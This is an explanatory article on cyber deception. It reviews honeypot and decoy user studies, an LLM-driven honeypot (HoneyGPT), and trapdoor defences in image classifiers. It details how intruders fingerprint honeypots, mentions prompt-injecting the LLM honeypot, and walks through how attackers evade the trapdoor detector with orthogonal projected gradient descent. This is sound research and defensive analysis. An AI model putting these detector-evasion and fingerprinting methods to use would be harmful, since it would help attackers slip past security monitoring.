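Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. This is encouraging for detection, but a single packet sent to any decoy raised an alert, and anyone who scanned the whole network would send one. Few companies would run as many decoys as real machines, and an intruder is much more likely to miss them when they make up 10% of the network.

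Participants who faced decoys without a warning often blamed themselves or their tools. They kept repeating attacks that could not work, which probably explains their 3,015 failure messages. In their final reports, equal numbers called the network secure and insecure, while in every other group at least twice as many called it insecure as secure.

The decoys were still useful against participants who had been warned about deception. Warned participants touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, and selected twice as many decoys as targets in their main attack tool. Some seem to have looked for the deception, and one thought this had wasted a lot of time.

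Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned group made less progress, but the warning may also have made people more careful about logging in. Decoys that raised an alert only when someone tried to log in would have detected half as many warned participants as unwarned ones.

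The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out the non-significant comparisons for lack of space. With that many comparisons, a few differences will fall just below p = 0.05 by chance, so a result such as the lower keystroke count (p = 0.047) means little on its own. The measures of progress mostly agree, which is more convincing, though they come from the same people and partly measure the same thing. The participants also had one day for work that more than half of them said normally takes a week or longer, and they faced no punishment if caught.

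*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception inside the computers instead of extra machines on the network. The deception stopped participants from completing a specific data theft and left them more confused and surprised. Since this task had a definite end, the result is easier to interpret than Tularosa's measures of partial progress.

### Is belief in decoys enough?

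Some Tularosa participants were warned about decoys when none were installed, which tested whether belief in decoys is enough to hinder intruders. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that the warning had no statistically significant effect on their attacks. The warned participants reported fewer successes on average than the group with neither decoys nor a warning, but the difference may be chance, and the two groups launched almost the same number of EternalBlue attacks against real computers.

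Some did blame the imaginary deception. One complained that the network was full of it and that most of the day had been wasted on false leads. The researchers suspect their simulated network was too tidy. A real one has broken services, forgotten accounts and odd settings that a suspicious intruder could mistake for traps.

*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that Tularosa participants who believed deception was in use were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration. This does not show that the belief caused the frustration, because the researchers could randomly assign the warning about deception but not the belief. Someone whose attacks keep failing may start to suspect deception because of the failures.

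A smaller 2025 study, *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'*, also used a false warning. Reeves and Ashenden gave ten security professionals a map of a simulated network with 972 nodes, which stood for users, computers and groups. The participants planned a route from accounts they already controlled to the administrators' group. The researchers then told them that some nodes were decoys and asked them to plan again.

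Six participants produced a second route. These routes averaged 7.7 nodes, up from 6.7, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The other four could not settle on a specific route, which may matter more than the change in length. Nobody planned a second route without hearing about decoys, so we can't tell how much the routes would have changed anyway. The participants also planned on a map and never carried out the attack.

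Participants' comments show that a warning about decoys can make bait less attractive. One participant was pleased to find an account labelled as a default administrator within easy reach, but after the warning thought it looked too tempting and considered avoiding it. A warning, like a fake honeypot, might therefore protect a real weakness for a while, but it would also keep careful intruders away from the decoys.

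Reeves and Ashenden also calculated where an algorithm would have placed decoys to intercept these routes. Six decoys were enough to catch every route that participants planned before and after the warning. With fewer than six, the decoys caught fewer of the routes planned after the warning than before it. There were too few routes to test this difference statistically, but it suggests that publicity is riskier for an organisation with only a few decoys.

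### Bait that keeps an intruder busy

*Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better bait would hold an intruder's attention. In the experiment, 33 skilled attackers had two one-hour missions to steal files from a company. In each mission they could reach two recently updated servers, one running a recent program with a security flaw and the other running a flawed program so old, or so unusual on Windows, that it should have looked suspicious.

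Both missions included the odd server, but in one the researchers also added about 20 files resembling those the attackers wanted. The median number of interactions with the server rose from 40 to 104, which would give a defender more chances to notice the intruder.

However, the attackers did not steal fewer of the real target files. They spent more time on the odd server, but that increase could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The defender got more alerts but no evidence that the bait had protected the data, so somebody would still have to respond to the alerts in time.

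Bhat and colleagues attribute the effect to base-rate neglect, meaning that the attackers noticed an easy flaw and gave too little weight to how unlikely it was on a modern server. A simpler explanation is that the attackers stayed because they found files that looked like the ones they had come for. Scores on a questionnaire that measured base-rate neglect did not predict whose behaviour would change, which makes the simpler explanation more plausible.

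Few experiments like these exist, partly because suitable participants are hard to find. For one control group in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), 238 people expressed interest but only 20 completed the two days of hacking. In *Beyond Guesswork* (2026), Kahlhofer and Krieger still consider the basic methods for measuring deception underdeveloped.

### How intruders recognise decoys

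Only one Tularosa participant correctly identified any of the decoys, even though they were crude. This person also mistook several real computers for fakes and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." Real intruders may have weeks to look around and can use several kinds of clue.

An intruder can find some clues before touching the network. Participants in Reeves and Ashenden's study often mentioned LinkedIn. If an account seems to belong to a system administrator but LinkedIn shows nobody of that name at the company, the account may be fake. Job advertisements can also give clues, because they often list the security products that applicants should know. One participant thought that a sophisticated attacker might even buy the same deception product and study its decoys.

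Intruders can also detect a honeypot over the network. A low-interaction honeypot usually imitates a service using different software, so it may identify itself as a particular version of a login program but answer a badly formed message in a way that version never would. An attacker can send the same message to a genuine copy and compare the answers. Provos disguised Honeyd with the fingerprints in Nmap's database, but that protected it only against the tests Nmap used.

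Once someone has found a reliable difference between a honeypot and a real system, a program can check for it at any number of addresses. In 2018 Alexander Vetterl and Richard Clayton published *Bitter Harvest*, a study of how to fingerprint low- and medium-interaction honeypots across the whole internet. A medium-interaction honeypot imitates more than a login prompt but has no complete operating system behind it. Such fingerprinting threatens everyone who runs a popular honeypot program, because all copies share the same mistakes.

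Default settings cause a similar problem. If hundreds of owners install the same honeypot and leave its standard computer name, user accounts and files unchanged, an attacker who has seen one can recognise the rest. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) reports an experiment on a network of 40 machines, 20 of them honeypots. Participants attacked the honeypots more often and stole more data from them when the researchers hid their distinguishing features than when the default settings were visible. The sample was small and the participants were not professional penetration testers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

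After logging in, an intruder can look for signs of normal use. A payroll server should have recently changed files and users who log in at ordinary hours. If every document dates from the same afternoon, somebody probably created them together. One of Reeves and Ashenden's participants said that the description of a false account might be a little too well written. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* warns that either very little bait or a great deal of it strongly suggests a honeypot.

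Timing can also reveal a decoy. The Unix command "sleep 10" makes a real computer wait ten seconds, so an intruder can recognise an imitation that replies immediately. Slow replies are harder to interpret, because networks and busy computers often cause delays.

An intruder can combine several weak clues. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that a server is a honeypot, so the odds are 1 to 9. He then finds that all the files have the same date, which he considers four times as likely on a honeypot as on a real server. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If he also finds no sign of recent logins, and considers that five times as likely on a honeypot, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%. This assumes that the clues are independent. A real server that was newly installed could show both, so he should be less confident that he has found a honeypot.

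*Honeypot Deception Tactics* notes that distrust spreads more easily than trust. A single obvious mistake can make an intruder doubt everything else on the machine, and he may tell others about it. But most attacks are automated, and the attacking programs usually do not look for such mistakes. A crude honeypot can therefore record many attacks while the patient intruder its owner most wants to catch recognises and avoids it.

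### Replies written by a language model

Many of these clues arise because programmers cannot prepare an answer to every command. A language model can make up answers as it goes along, as Cheswick did by hand for Berferd. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built HoneyGPT, a honeypot that uses ChatGPT to imitate a computer's command line.

Invented answers have to remain consistent. If an intruder creates a file, makes it executable and then runs it, the third reply must not claim that the file does not exist. HoneyGPT deals with each command as follows:

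1. A program that handles the connection passes the command to a second program, which writes a prompt for ChatGPT. The prompt contains general rules, a description of the imaginary computer, earlier commands and replies, and a list of the changes that the intruder has made so far.
2. ChatGPT returns the text to display, a description of any new change, and a score from 0 to 4 for the command's effect on the system. Reading a file scores 0, for example, and deleting one scores 4.
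3. The intruder sees only the text. The second program adds the new change to its list and stores the score.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so HoneyGPT has to drop part of a long conversation. It reduces the old scores after every command and, when the prompt becomes too long, removes the exchange with the lowest score. If each step multiplies a score by 0.6, a deletion that scored 4 falls to about 0.86 after three further commands, below a new command that scored 1. HoneyGPT keeps the list of changes, so it can still take account of the deletion after dropping the exchange.

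An intruder might exploit a weakness in this method. ChatGPT may invent a file's contents when the intruder first opens it. Reading a file scores 0, so HoneyGPT drops that exchange early, and the list of changes may not include the contents because reading the file changed nothing. If the intruder opens the file again much later, he could see different contents.

Wang and colleagues first replayed 160 attack sessions, containing 1,489 commands, that other researchers had recorded with Cowrie, a popular medium-interaction honeypot. HoneyGPT with GPT-4 responded to every command in 159 of the sessions, and Cowrie did so in 131. This test was easy to pass, because any reply counted as long as the honeypot did not crash, even a message that a service was unavailable. Because the sessions were recordings, the test also couldn't show whether a live attacker would have become suspicious and left.

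In the same test, the attackers' commands succeeded more often on HoneyGPT than on a real operating system. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because success encourages an attacker to continue, but a machine on which too many commands work is also suspicious. They acknowledge that the model sometimes gives normal-looking output for a command that contains an error, so an intruder could test it by deliberately entering an invalid command.

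The researchers then ran HoneyGPT and Cowrie on the same network for three months. In one case, an attacker searched for programs that were mining cryptocurrency, perhaps to find out whether a rival had arrived first. Cowrie showed none and the session ended, while HoneyGPT produced a plausible list and the attacker continued. HoneyGPT also recorded six types of action that Cowrie had not. However, the researchers had set up HoneyGPT to resemble a powerful server that would attract miners and had left Cowrie on its default settings, so some of the difference may come from the setup rather than HoneyGPT's language model.

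Attackers who ran a fixed list of commands ignored the replies, so better replies did not keep them any longer. ChatGPT also occasionally refused a command for safety reasons, and very long scripts could exceed its limits. An intruder who suspects a language model might type instructions to it, a form of prompt injection, although Wang and colleagues had not seen anyone do this. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they could still invent two versions of the same file.

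T-Pot, Deutsche Telekom's collection of honeypot software, now includes two honeypots that use language models. Galah answers web requests, and Beelzebub can imitate SSH, a service for controlling computers remotely. Deutsche Telekom claims that Galah keeps attackers engaged for significantly longer and that such systems remove the effort and risks of high-interaction honeypots, but it presented no measurements to support either claim.

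### Risks and legal limits for the owner

An intruder who takes over a high-interaction honeypot may use it to send spam, attack strangers or look for a way into the owner's real network. Owners can limit outgoing connections, as the Honeynet Project did, but an intruder can test for those limits. If he sends an attack to another machine he controls and it never arrives, he has reason to suspect a honeypot. The owner may have to accept a less convincing decoy to avoid helping with a crime.

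A language model that only describes the effects of commands gives the intruder no working computer to misuse, which supports part of Deutsche Telekom's claim. The software connecting the intruder to the model could still have flaws. He could also send so many commands that the owner reaches the limit on requests to the model, a problem Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

If an intruder uses a honeypot to harm someone else, the victim may blame the honeypot's owner. Whether a court would agree depends on the country and the owner's precautions. An owner who deliberately connected a vulnerable machine to the internet and then ignored it would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

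Recording intruders raises privacy questions. In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting the contents of communications, with exceptions for a party to the communication and for service providers protecting their own property. The owner of a decoy can probably make a good case under these exceptions for recording commands sent to it. The case is weaker if the owner also records other people's messages that the intruder relays through the machine. In the European Union, even an IP address can be personal data, so an owner may need a lawful reason to store one and a limit on how long to keep it.

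*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) notes that honeypot experiments necessarily conflict with the norm of informed consent, and asks researchers to weigh possible harm to other systems, to themselves and to the attacker. The Tularosa researchers could ask for consent because they had recruited their attackers, but researchers studying real intruders cannot ask without revealing the honeypot.

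Some owners of decoys worry about entrapment, a defence in American criminal law for people whom government agents induced to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. The defence rarely applies when a private company runs a decoy for its own protection, because the company is not acting as a government agent. A decoy that waits on a network also does little to persuade anyone, since an intruder who finds it was already looking for something to attack. The defence becomes more relevant if the police direct the operation and encourage a particular person to break in.

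## How can a decoy be built into a neural network?

An attacker who wants a car's camera system to misread a stop sign only has to alter the sign, and he can work out the alteration on his own computer if he has a copy of the model. Because he never breaks into a network, a fake server cannot catch him, and a decoy meant for him has to be part of the model.

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues trained image classifiers to contain decoys called trapdoors, which an attacker should find before the model's natural weaknesses. A detector then checks every submitted image for signs of a trapdoor. Shan and colleagues first circulated the idea in 2019. Most other defences try to remove weaknesses or make them harder to find, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists trapdoors under "others".

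### How an attacker searches for an adversarial example

An image classifier assigns a probability to each of its labels and outputs the most likely one. The loss measures how far the model is from giving a particular label, and is usually the negative natural logarithm of that label's probability. Suppose a traffic-sign model is shown a photograph of a stop sign and assigns the label "20 km/h speed limit" a probability of 0.001. The loss for that label is then −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If an attacker alters the photograph so that the probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1 and the model labels the stop sign as a speed limit.

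Random changes would rarely achieve this. But an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would lower the loss. He then moves each pixel a small distance α in the direction that helps:

new image = old image − α × sign(gradient of the loss for the target label)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many, and after each one it brings any pixel that has changed by more than a fixed limit back to that limit, so that people are unlikely to notice the change. In Shan and colleagues' tests, PGD took 100 steps and could change a pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. NIST (2025) describes optimisation of this kind as the common way to make adversarial examples when the attacker knows the whole model.

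The search is like walking downhill in fog. The walker follows the slope and stops at the bottom of a valley, which may not be the deepest. If the defender digs a wide valley near wherever walkers start, most should end up in it, and the defender knows what that valley looks like.

An earlier paper on backdoors, which shares four authors with the trapdoor paper, gives a reason to expect this. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, considered a backdoor with a trigger such as a small white square. Adding the square to any image produces the backdoor's label, so the smallest change that produces this label, *d*, cannot be larger than the trigger *T*:

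*d* ≤ |*T*|

The backdoor is a shortcut from almost any image to the same label, whereas an ordinary adversarial example works only for the image it was made for. The inequality proves that this shortcut exists, but a search that follows the gradient might still miss it, so Shan and colleagues tested whether attacks would find it.

### Planting and recognising a trapdoor

The defender first chooses a label to protect, such as "20 km/h", and stamps a faint pattern on some of the training images. Each pixel changes according to the formula

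*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *δ*,

where *x* is the pixel's original brightness, *δ* is the brightness of the pattern at that point, and *m* sets how strongly the pattern covers the image. Outside the pattern *m* is 0, so nothing changes. Inside it, Shan and colleagues generally used 0.1. A pixel with a brightness of 200 under a pattern value of 50 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. To protect a single label, they used a square of random noise, 6 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. The defender labels every stamped image "20 km/h", even if it shows a stop sign.

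The second step is to train the model on the ordinary and the stamped images together. Training looks for the model *F* that minimises

ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + λ × ℓ(*y*ₜ, *F*(*x* + Δ)).

Here ℓ is the loss, *y* is the correct label of image *x*, *y*ₜ is the protected label, and *x* + Δ is the image with the trapdoor pattern stamped on it. The first term trains the model to classify ordinary images correctly, and the second trains it to output "20 km/h" whenever the pattern is present. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. An attacker would install a backdoor in the same way, but here the model's owner does it.

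The model needs enough stamped images to learn the pattern. On traffic signs, it failed to learn the trapdoor, and detection failed too, when there were fewer than about 3 stamped images for every 100 clean ones. Anyone repeating the work would have to experiment with this ratio, because the paper's appendix gives it as 0.5 in a table but as 0.1 or 0.01 in the text.

In the third step, the defender records what the trapdoor does inside the network. A neural network processes an image in layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation. Shan and colleagues took the list of activations just before the final layer, which turns them into probabilities. If *g*(*x*) is this list for image *x*, the trapdoor signature is its average over many stamped images:

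*S* = average of *g*(*x* + Δ)

When somebody submits an image, the detector compares its activations with the signature using cosine similarity,

cos(*g*(*x*), *S*) = (*g*(*x*) · *S*) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ × ‖*S*‖),

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, however large their numbers are. For example, suppose the signature is (3, 1, 2), although real lists are much longer. An image with activations (6, 2, 3) has a similarity of 0.99, and one with activations (1, 5, 0) has a similarity of 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags the first as an attack and accepts the second.

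The defender chooses the threshold by measuring how similar many harmless images are to the trapdoor and picking a value that only, for example, 5% of them exceed. The defender therefore sets the false positive rate, which is 5% in the main results. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

The detector can recognise an attack that produces activations similar to those of the stamped pattern, even if the attack doesn't reproduce the pattern itself. The pattern can change a pixel by about 25 levels, while PGD was limited to 8, so PGD often could not have copied it exactly. The choice of neurons matters little. On traffic signs, a random sample of about 900 neurons from anywhere after the first two layers gave detection rates above 96%.

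In *HoneyModels*, Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) tried a related decoy, which they looked for in the image instead of the activations. They used a secret key to choose certain pixels, altered those pixels in part of the training set, and gave the altered images wrong labels. This was meant to make attacks on the model alter the same pixels. On handwritten digits, the detector caught only 54.0% of adversarial examples, with a false positive rate of 14.1%. In the abstract, 69.5% is given as the share of adversaries revealed, but that figure is the detector's overall accuracy. On photographs of objects, the detector did little better than guessing, catching 50.5% of adversarial examples with a false positive rate of 37.8%.

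One likely reason is that Abdou and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random. Their pattern did not lead to any particular label, so it gave an attacker's search no dependable shortcut. The two designs differ in too many ways to show how much using activations helped.

### A trapdoor for every label

A trapdoor for "20 km/h" protects only against attacks that aim at that label. An attacker who wants the stop sign to read "priority road" may never come near it. Shan and colleagues therefore extended the method to every label by adding up the trapdoor losses:

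ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + λ × Σ ℓ(*y*ₜ, *F*(*x* + Δₜ)), summed over every label *y*ₜ other than *y*

Each label has its own pattern Δₜ, made of five squares scattered at random over the image. The squares are 3 pixels wide, or 21 in the face recognition model, which uses larger images. Shan and colleagues chose the random brightness values separately for each trapdoor, so that different trapdoors would produce different activations. The detector compares an image only with the signature of the label that the model has just given it, so it makes one comparison per image even with 1,283 trapdoors.

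The extra training was manageable. The traffic-sign and face models needed 30 passes through the training data instead of 20, and the other two needed no extra passes. Shan and colleagues suspected that trapdoors interfere with each other when a model has very many of them, and left finding better ways to place them for later work.

### What the attacker knows

Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers have the trapdoored model, including all its internal values, but neither its training data nor the detector. They then distinguished three types by what else they know:

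- A static attacker has never heard of the defence and attacks the model as if it were unprotected.
- A skilled attacker knows that the model contains trapdoors and that a detector examines activations, but does not know the patterns.
- An oracle attacker knows each pattern's shape, position and intensity, and can calculate the signatures from the model.

If a pattern leaks, the defender can replace it, but this means training the model again because the trapdoor is part of the model. Retraining takes much more work than changing a password or inventing another false patient for a hospital database.

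The main results are for static attackers, who are in much the same position as the Tularosa participants who faced decoys without a warning.

### The original results

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on four standard image datasets. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net attacks, which try to keep the change as small as possible while lowering the loss. They also used BPDA, which approximates the gradient when a defence hides it, and SPSA, which takes small random steps and observes the result instead of using the gradient. The table shows the results with a trapdoor for every label and a false positive rate of 5%.

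| Images | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Attacks detected, worst to best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1% to 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6% to 98.3% |
| Objects (CIFAR10) | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0% to 100% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8% to 100% |

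The detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from every method, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04%. At a 2% false positive rate, it still caught at least 88.3%. When only one label was protected, it caught at least 93.8% at a 5% false positive rate.

As a control, Shan and colleagues made the same comparison in a traffic-sign model without a trapdoor. Adversarial and ordinary images showed no clear difference in similarity, so the trapdoor seems to have shaped the attacks, as intended.

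With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks on the trapdoored models succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on the original models. The trapdoor did not make the models noticeably easier to fool, but it did not protect them by itself either. A copy of a trapdoored model that runs without the detector is therefore as vulnerable as a model without a trapdoor.

Trapdoors also compared well with earlier detectors. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) simplifies an image and checks whether the model's answer changes much. It caught 33% of FGSM attacks on the object images, while trapdoors caught 97%. LID, which measures a geometric property of the activations, caught fewer than 2% of Carlini-Wagner attacks when Shan and colleagues set the attack to produce very confident wrong answers. Trapdoors caught at least 97%. Shan and colleagues thought such an attack is more likely to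 follow the trapdoor's strong shortcut than to stop in a small natural dip.

These were all known attacks that nobody had adapted to trapdoors. NIST points out that researchers in this field have often tested defences against fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attacks have then broken those defences.

### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues also gave two theorems about trapdoors. They call a trapdoor effective if stamping it on any image from another class produces the protected label with a probability of at least 1 − μ, where μ is small:

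Pr(*F*(*x* + Δ) = *y*ₜ) ≥ 1 − μ

The first theorem concerns an attacker's altered image *A*(*x*). If its activations point in nearly the same direction as those of the stamped image, so that

cos(*g*(*A*(*x*)), *g*(*x* + Δ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1,

then the attack also succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − μ.

The second theorem covers an attacker whose images come from a different source than the defender's training images. Let ρ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. An attack that resembles the trapdoor succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). If the trapdoor works on 99% of the defender's images (μ = 0.01) and ρ is 0.04, the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time.

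Neither result is surprising, because the model chooses its label from the activations, and nearly identical activations should usually lead to the same label. The proof is rather loose. It treats two lists of activations as nearly equal if they point in nearly the same direction, although one could have much larger numbers than the other. It also assumes that the remaining difference between them does not depend on the image.

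More importantly, the theorems show that inputs resembling the trapdoor succeed as attacks, whereas a defender needs to know the converse, that inputs that succeed as attacks resemble the trapdoor. If a homeowner leaves one door unlocked and points a camera at it, proving that a burglar who uses that door will get in doesn't prove that nobody will climb through a window.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that an attacker will always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments for that part of the argument. In their abstract, however, they claim to prove analytically that attack inputs will have activations very similar to those of trapdoors, which goes further than their theorems. In the experiments, six existing attack methods nearly always produced such inputs, but this does not rule out another method that would avoid the trapdoor.

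### Is a trapdoor like an ordinary honeypot?

A trapdoor attracts attackers who search by optimisation, but many real attackers don't search that way. NIST describes a study of 4,600 images that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. NIST also mentions a man in New Jersey who, according to prosecutors, used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. Trying on wigs doesn't involve minimising a loss function, so there is no reason to expect it to lead an attacker into a trapdoor.

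A static attacker is unlikely to tell a trapdoor from a natural weakness. His search produces a slightly altered image that the model misclassifies, which is what he wanted, so he has no reason to examine the activations it produces. Attackers who know about trapdoors can try to avoid them. Carlini (2020) broke the original version of the defense in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, and Shan and colleagues then amended it.

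With this decoy, the defender sees less of the attack than Stoll or Cheswick, who could watch an intruder type each command. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the whole search on his own computer, so the defender sees only the finished image, and only if the attacker submits it to a system that has the detector.

The biggest difference from a decoy server is that harmless traffic rarely reaches the server, while all the model's traffic passes through the trapdoor detector. The stamped pattern itself has no legitimate use, since ordinary users don't put faint squares of noise on their photographs. But the detector measures how similar every submitted image is to a trapdoor, and the defender has set it so that about 5% of harmless images raise an alarm.

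### Most alerts would be false

The base-rate problem that Axelsson described for intrusion detection therefore applies here too. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula for precision:

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false positive rate. Suppose a service receives a million images and 100 of them are attacks, so π is one in 10,000. A trapdoor detector that catches 94% of attacks finds 94 of them. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless images. The precision is 94 / 50,089, or about 0.2%, so staff would investigate more than 500 false alarms for every attack detected.

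| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision with 94% detection and 5% false positives | Precision with 88.3% detection and 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The second column of results uses the stricter threshold that Shan and colleagues reported. It roughly doubles the precision when attacks are rare, but nearly all the alerts are still false. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,600, while still catching 94% of attacks, for half of its alerts to be real. A threshold that strict would probably miss many more attacks.

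*Feature Squeezing* aimed for a false positive rate below 5% because most real inputs are harmless, but even that is too high if attacks are as rare as in this example.

Researchers often report a detector's AUC, which measures how well the detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Trapdoors protecting a single label had an AUC above 0.98. But AUC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so a detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a different field, the detection of hijacked AI agents. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were real.

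The same study found that precision also depends on which harmless cases a detector is given, because some look much more like attacks than others. Shan and colleagues used ordinary images from standard collections. On a real road, rain, glare and dirty lenses might push the false positive rate above or below the 5% in the tests.

The harm from the false alarms depends on how the owner handles them. A face recognition lock could prompt the person to look at the camera again, which would be a small nuisance for one employee in 20. A car that classified ten images of road signs a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and it could not stop each time for a human to check.

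An owner could also wait for several alerts from the same account before acting. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row on harmless images would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The real chance is probably higher, because a face that triggers the detector once may well do so again, and an honest employee might repeatedly be mistaken for an attacker.

Some uses of trapdoors might avoid this problem because they don't rely on an alert to tell attacks from ordinary inputs. *Trap-MID* (2024) adapted the idea to defend against model inversion, an attack that tries to recover private training data, such as a photograph of a person whose face the model can recognise. The attacker searches for the image that the model most strongly matches to that person's name. A trapdoor creates a shortcut for this search too, and if the search ends there, the attacker gets an image shaped by the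 planted pattern instead of the person's face.

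## Did trapdoors hold against attackers who knew about them?

Trapdoors did not hold against informed attackers who had a copy of the model. After a conference accepted the trapdoor paper in 2020, Carlini, a researcher at Google, offered to test the defence. He defeated the basic version two and a half hours after first looking at the code. Shan and colleagues amended the defence before publication, but in 2021 Carlini and four researchers at Berkeley defeated an amended version too.

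### Removing the trapdoor

Shan and colleagues had already tested several ways an informed attacker might respond. In one, the attacker removes the trapdoor from their copy of the model, searches for adversarial examples on the cleaned copy, and submits them to the real system. This can work because an adversarial example made for one model sometimes fools another, which researchers call transfer.

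Shan and colleagues first tried pruning, which deletes neurons that seem redundant. The pruned models lost more than 32% of their accuracy on ordinary images, and fewer than 5% of the attacks made on them worked on the originals. Next they tested an attacker who knew the exact trapdoor pattern and trained a copy of the model to ignore it. The pattern then produced its label about 2% of the time, down from 99%. On traffic signs, the detector caught 7.4% of the attacks made on this copy. But at most 6.7% of the attacks in any test fooled the model in use.

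Even an attacker who had the model from before the defender added any trapdoor did no better, with at most 3% of attacks transferring to the trapdoored model. This surprised Shan and colleagues, who concluded that adding a trapdoor changes a model a great deal. These tests required the attack to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so the rates may understate the danger from an attacker who only wants the model to make a mistake.

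Tools that look for backdoors did not help attackers either. *Neural Cleanse* searches for a label that is unusually easy to reach, but when every label has a trapdoor, none stands out.

But an attacker has no need to remove the trapdoor. He can search on the trapdoored model itself and steer around it.

### Steering around the trapdoor

To do that, he has to change the image so that the model gives a wrong label while the activations stay unlike the trapdoor signature. The usual method combines the two goals in one formula. If *r* is the change to image *x*, the attacker looks for the *r* that maximises

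ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x* + *r*)) − *w* × cos(*g*(*x* + *r*), *S*).

The first term is the loss for the correct label *y*, which the attacker wants to raise. The second is the similarity that the detector measures, and *w* sets how much weight the attacker gives it.

Carlini ran this search for 100 steps and kept every pixel within 8 levels of its original value, the limit that Shan and colleagues had used for PGD. The detector's AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had claimed an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks, which could make changes 6.3 times as large as Carlini's.

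Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why. They may have chosen the wrong values of *w*. Carlini found by trial and error that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked, so someone who tried only 1, 10 and 100 might have concluded that the defence was sound.

A more basic weakness of a weighted sum is that the search can keep pursuing a goal it has already met. Suppose the model already labels a doctored stop sign "20 km/h" with 60% probability. That is enough for the attack, but the search may go on to raise the probability to 99%, using up changes that could have made the image less like the trapdoor. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They also point out that the best weight may differ between the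 start and end of a search, so there may be no single value that works throughout.

Carlini therefore replaced the sum with two kinds of step. While the model still gives the correct label, the attacker steps towards a wrong one. Once the label is wrong, the attacker takes steps that reduce the similarity to the trapdoor, returning to the first kind if the label becomes correct again.

The two kinds of step often point in opposite directions, so each can undo the other's progress. To prevent this, the attacker removes from the first kind any part that would make the image more detectable. Let *u* be the gradient for misclassification and *v* the gradient for detection. The step becomes

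*u* − ((*u* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²) × *v*,

which is orthogonal to *v*, meaning at right angles to it.

For example, take an image with only two pixels, where *u* = (1, 1) and *v* = (1, 0). Brightening either pixel helps to fool the model, but brightening the first also makes the image more like the trapdoor. Here *u* · *v* = 1 and ‖*v*‖² = 1, so the step is

(1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 1).

The attacker brightens only the second pixel. The misclassification loss rises half as fast as it would if he followed *u*, but the similarity does not rise at all, at least for a small step. (The formula printed in Carlini's paper divides by the lengths of both gradients instead. It would give about (0.29, 1), which is not quite orthogonal.)

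The attacker gives up much less in a real image. Each small colour photograph in CIFAR10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and each step has to avoid only one direction in a space with that many dimensions.

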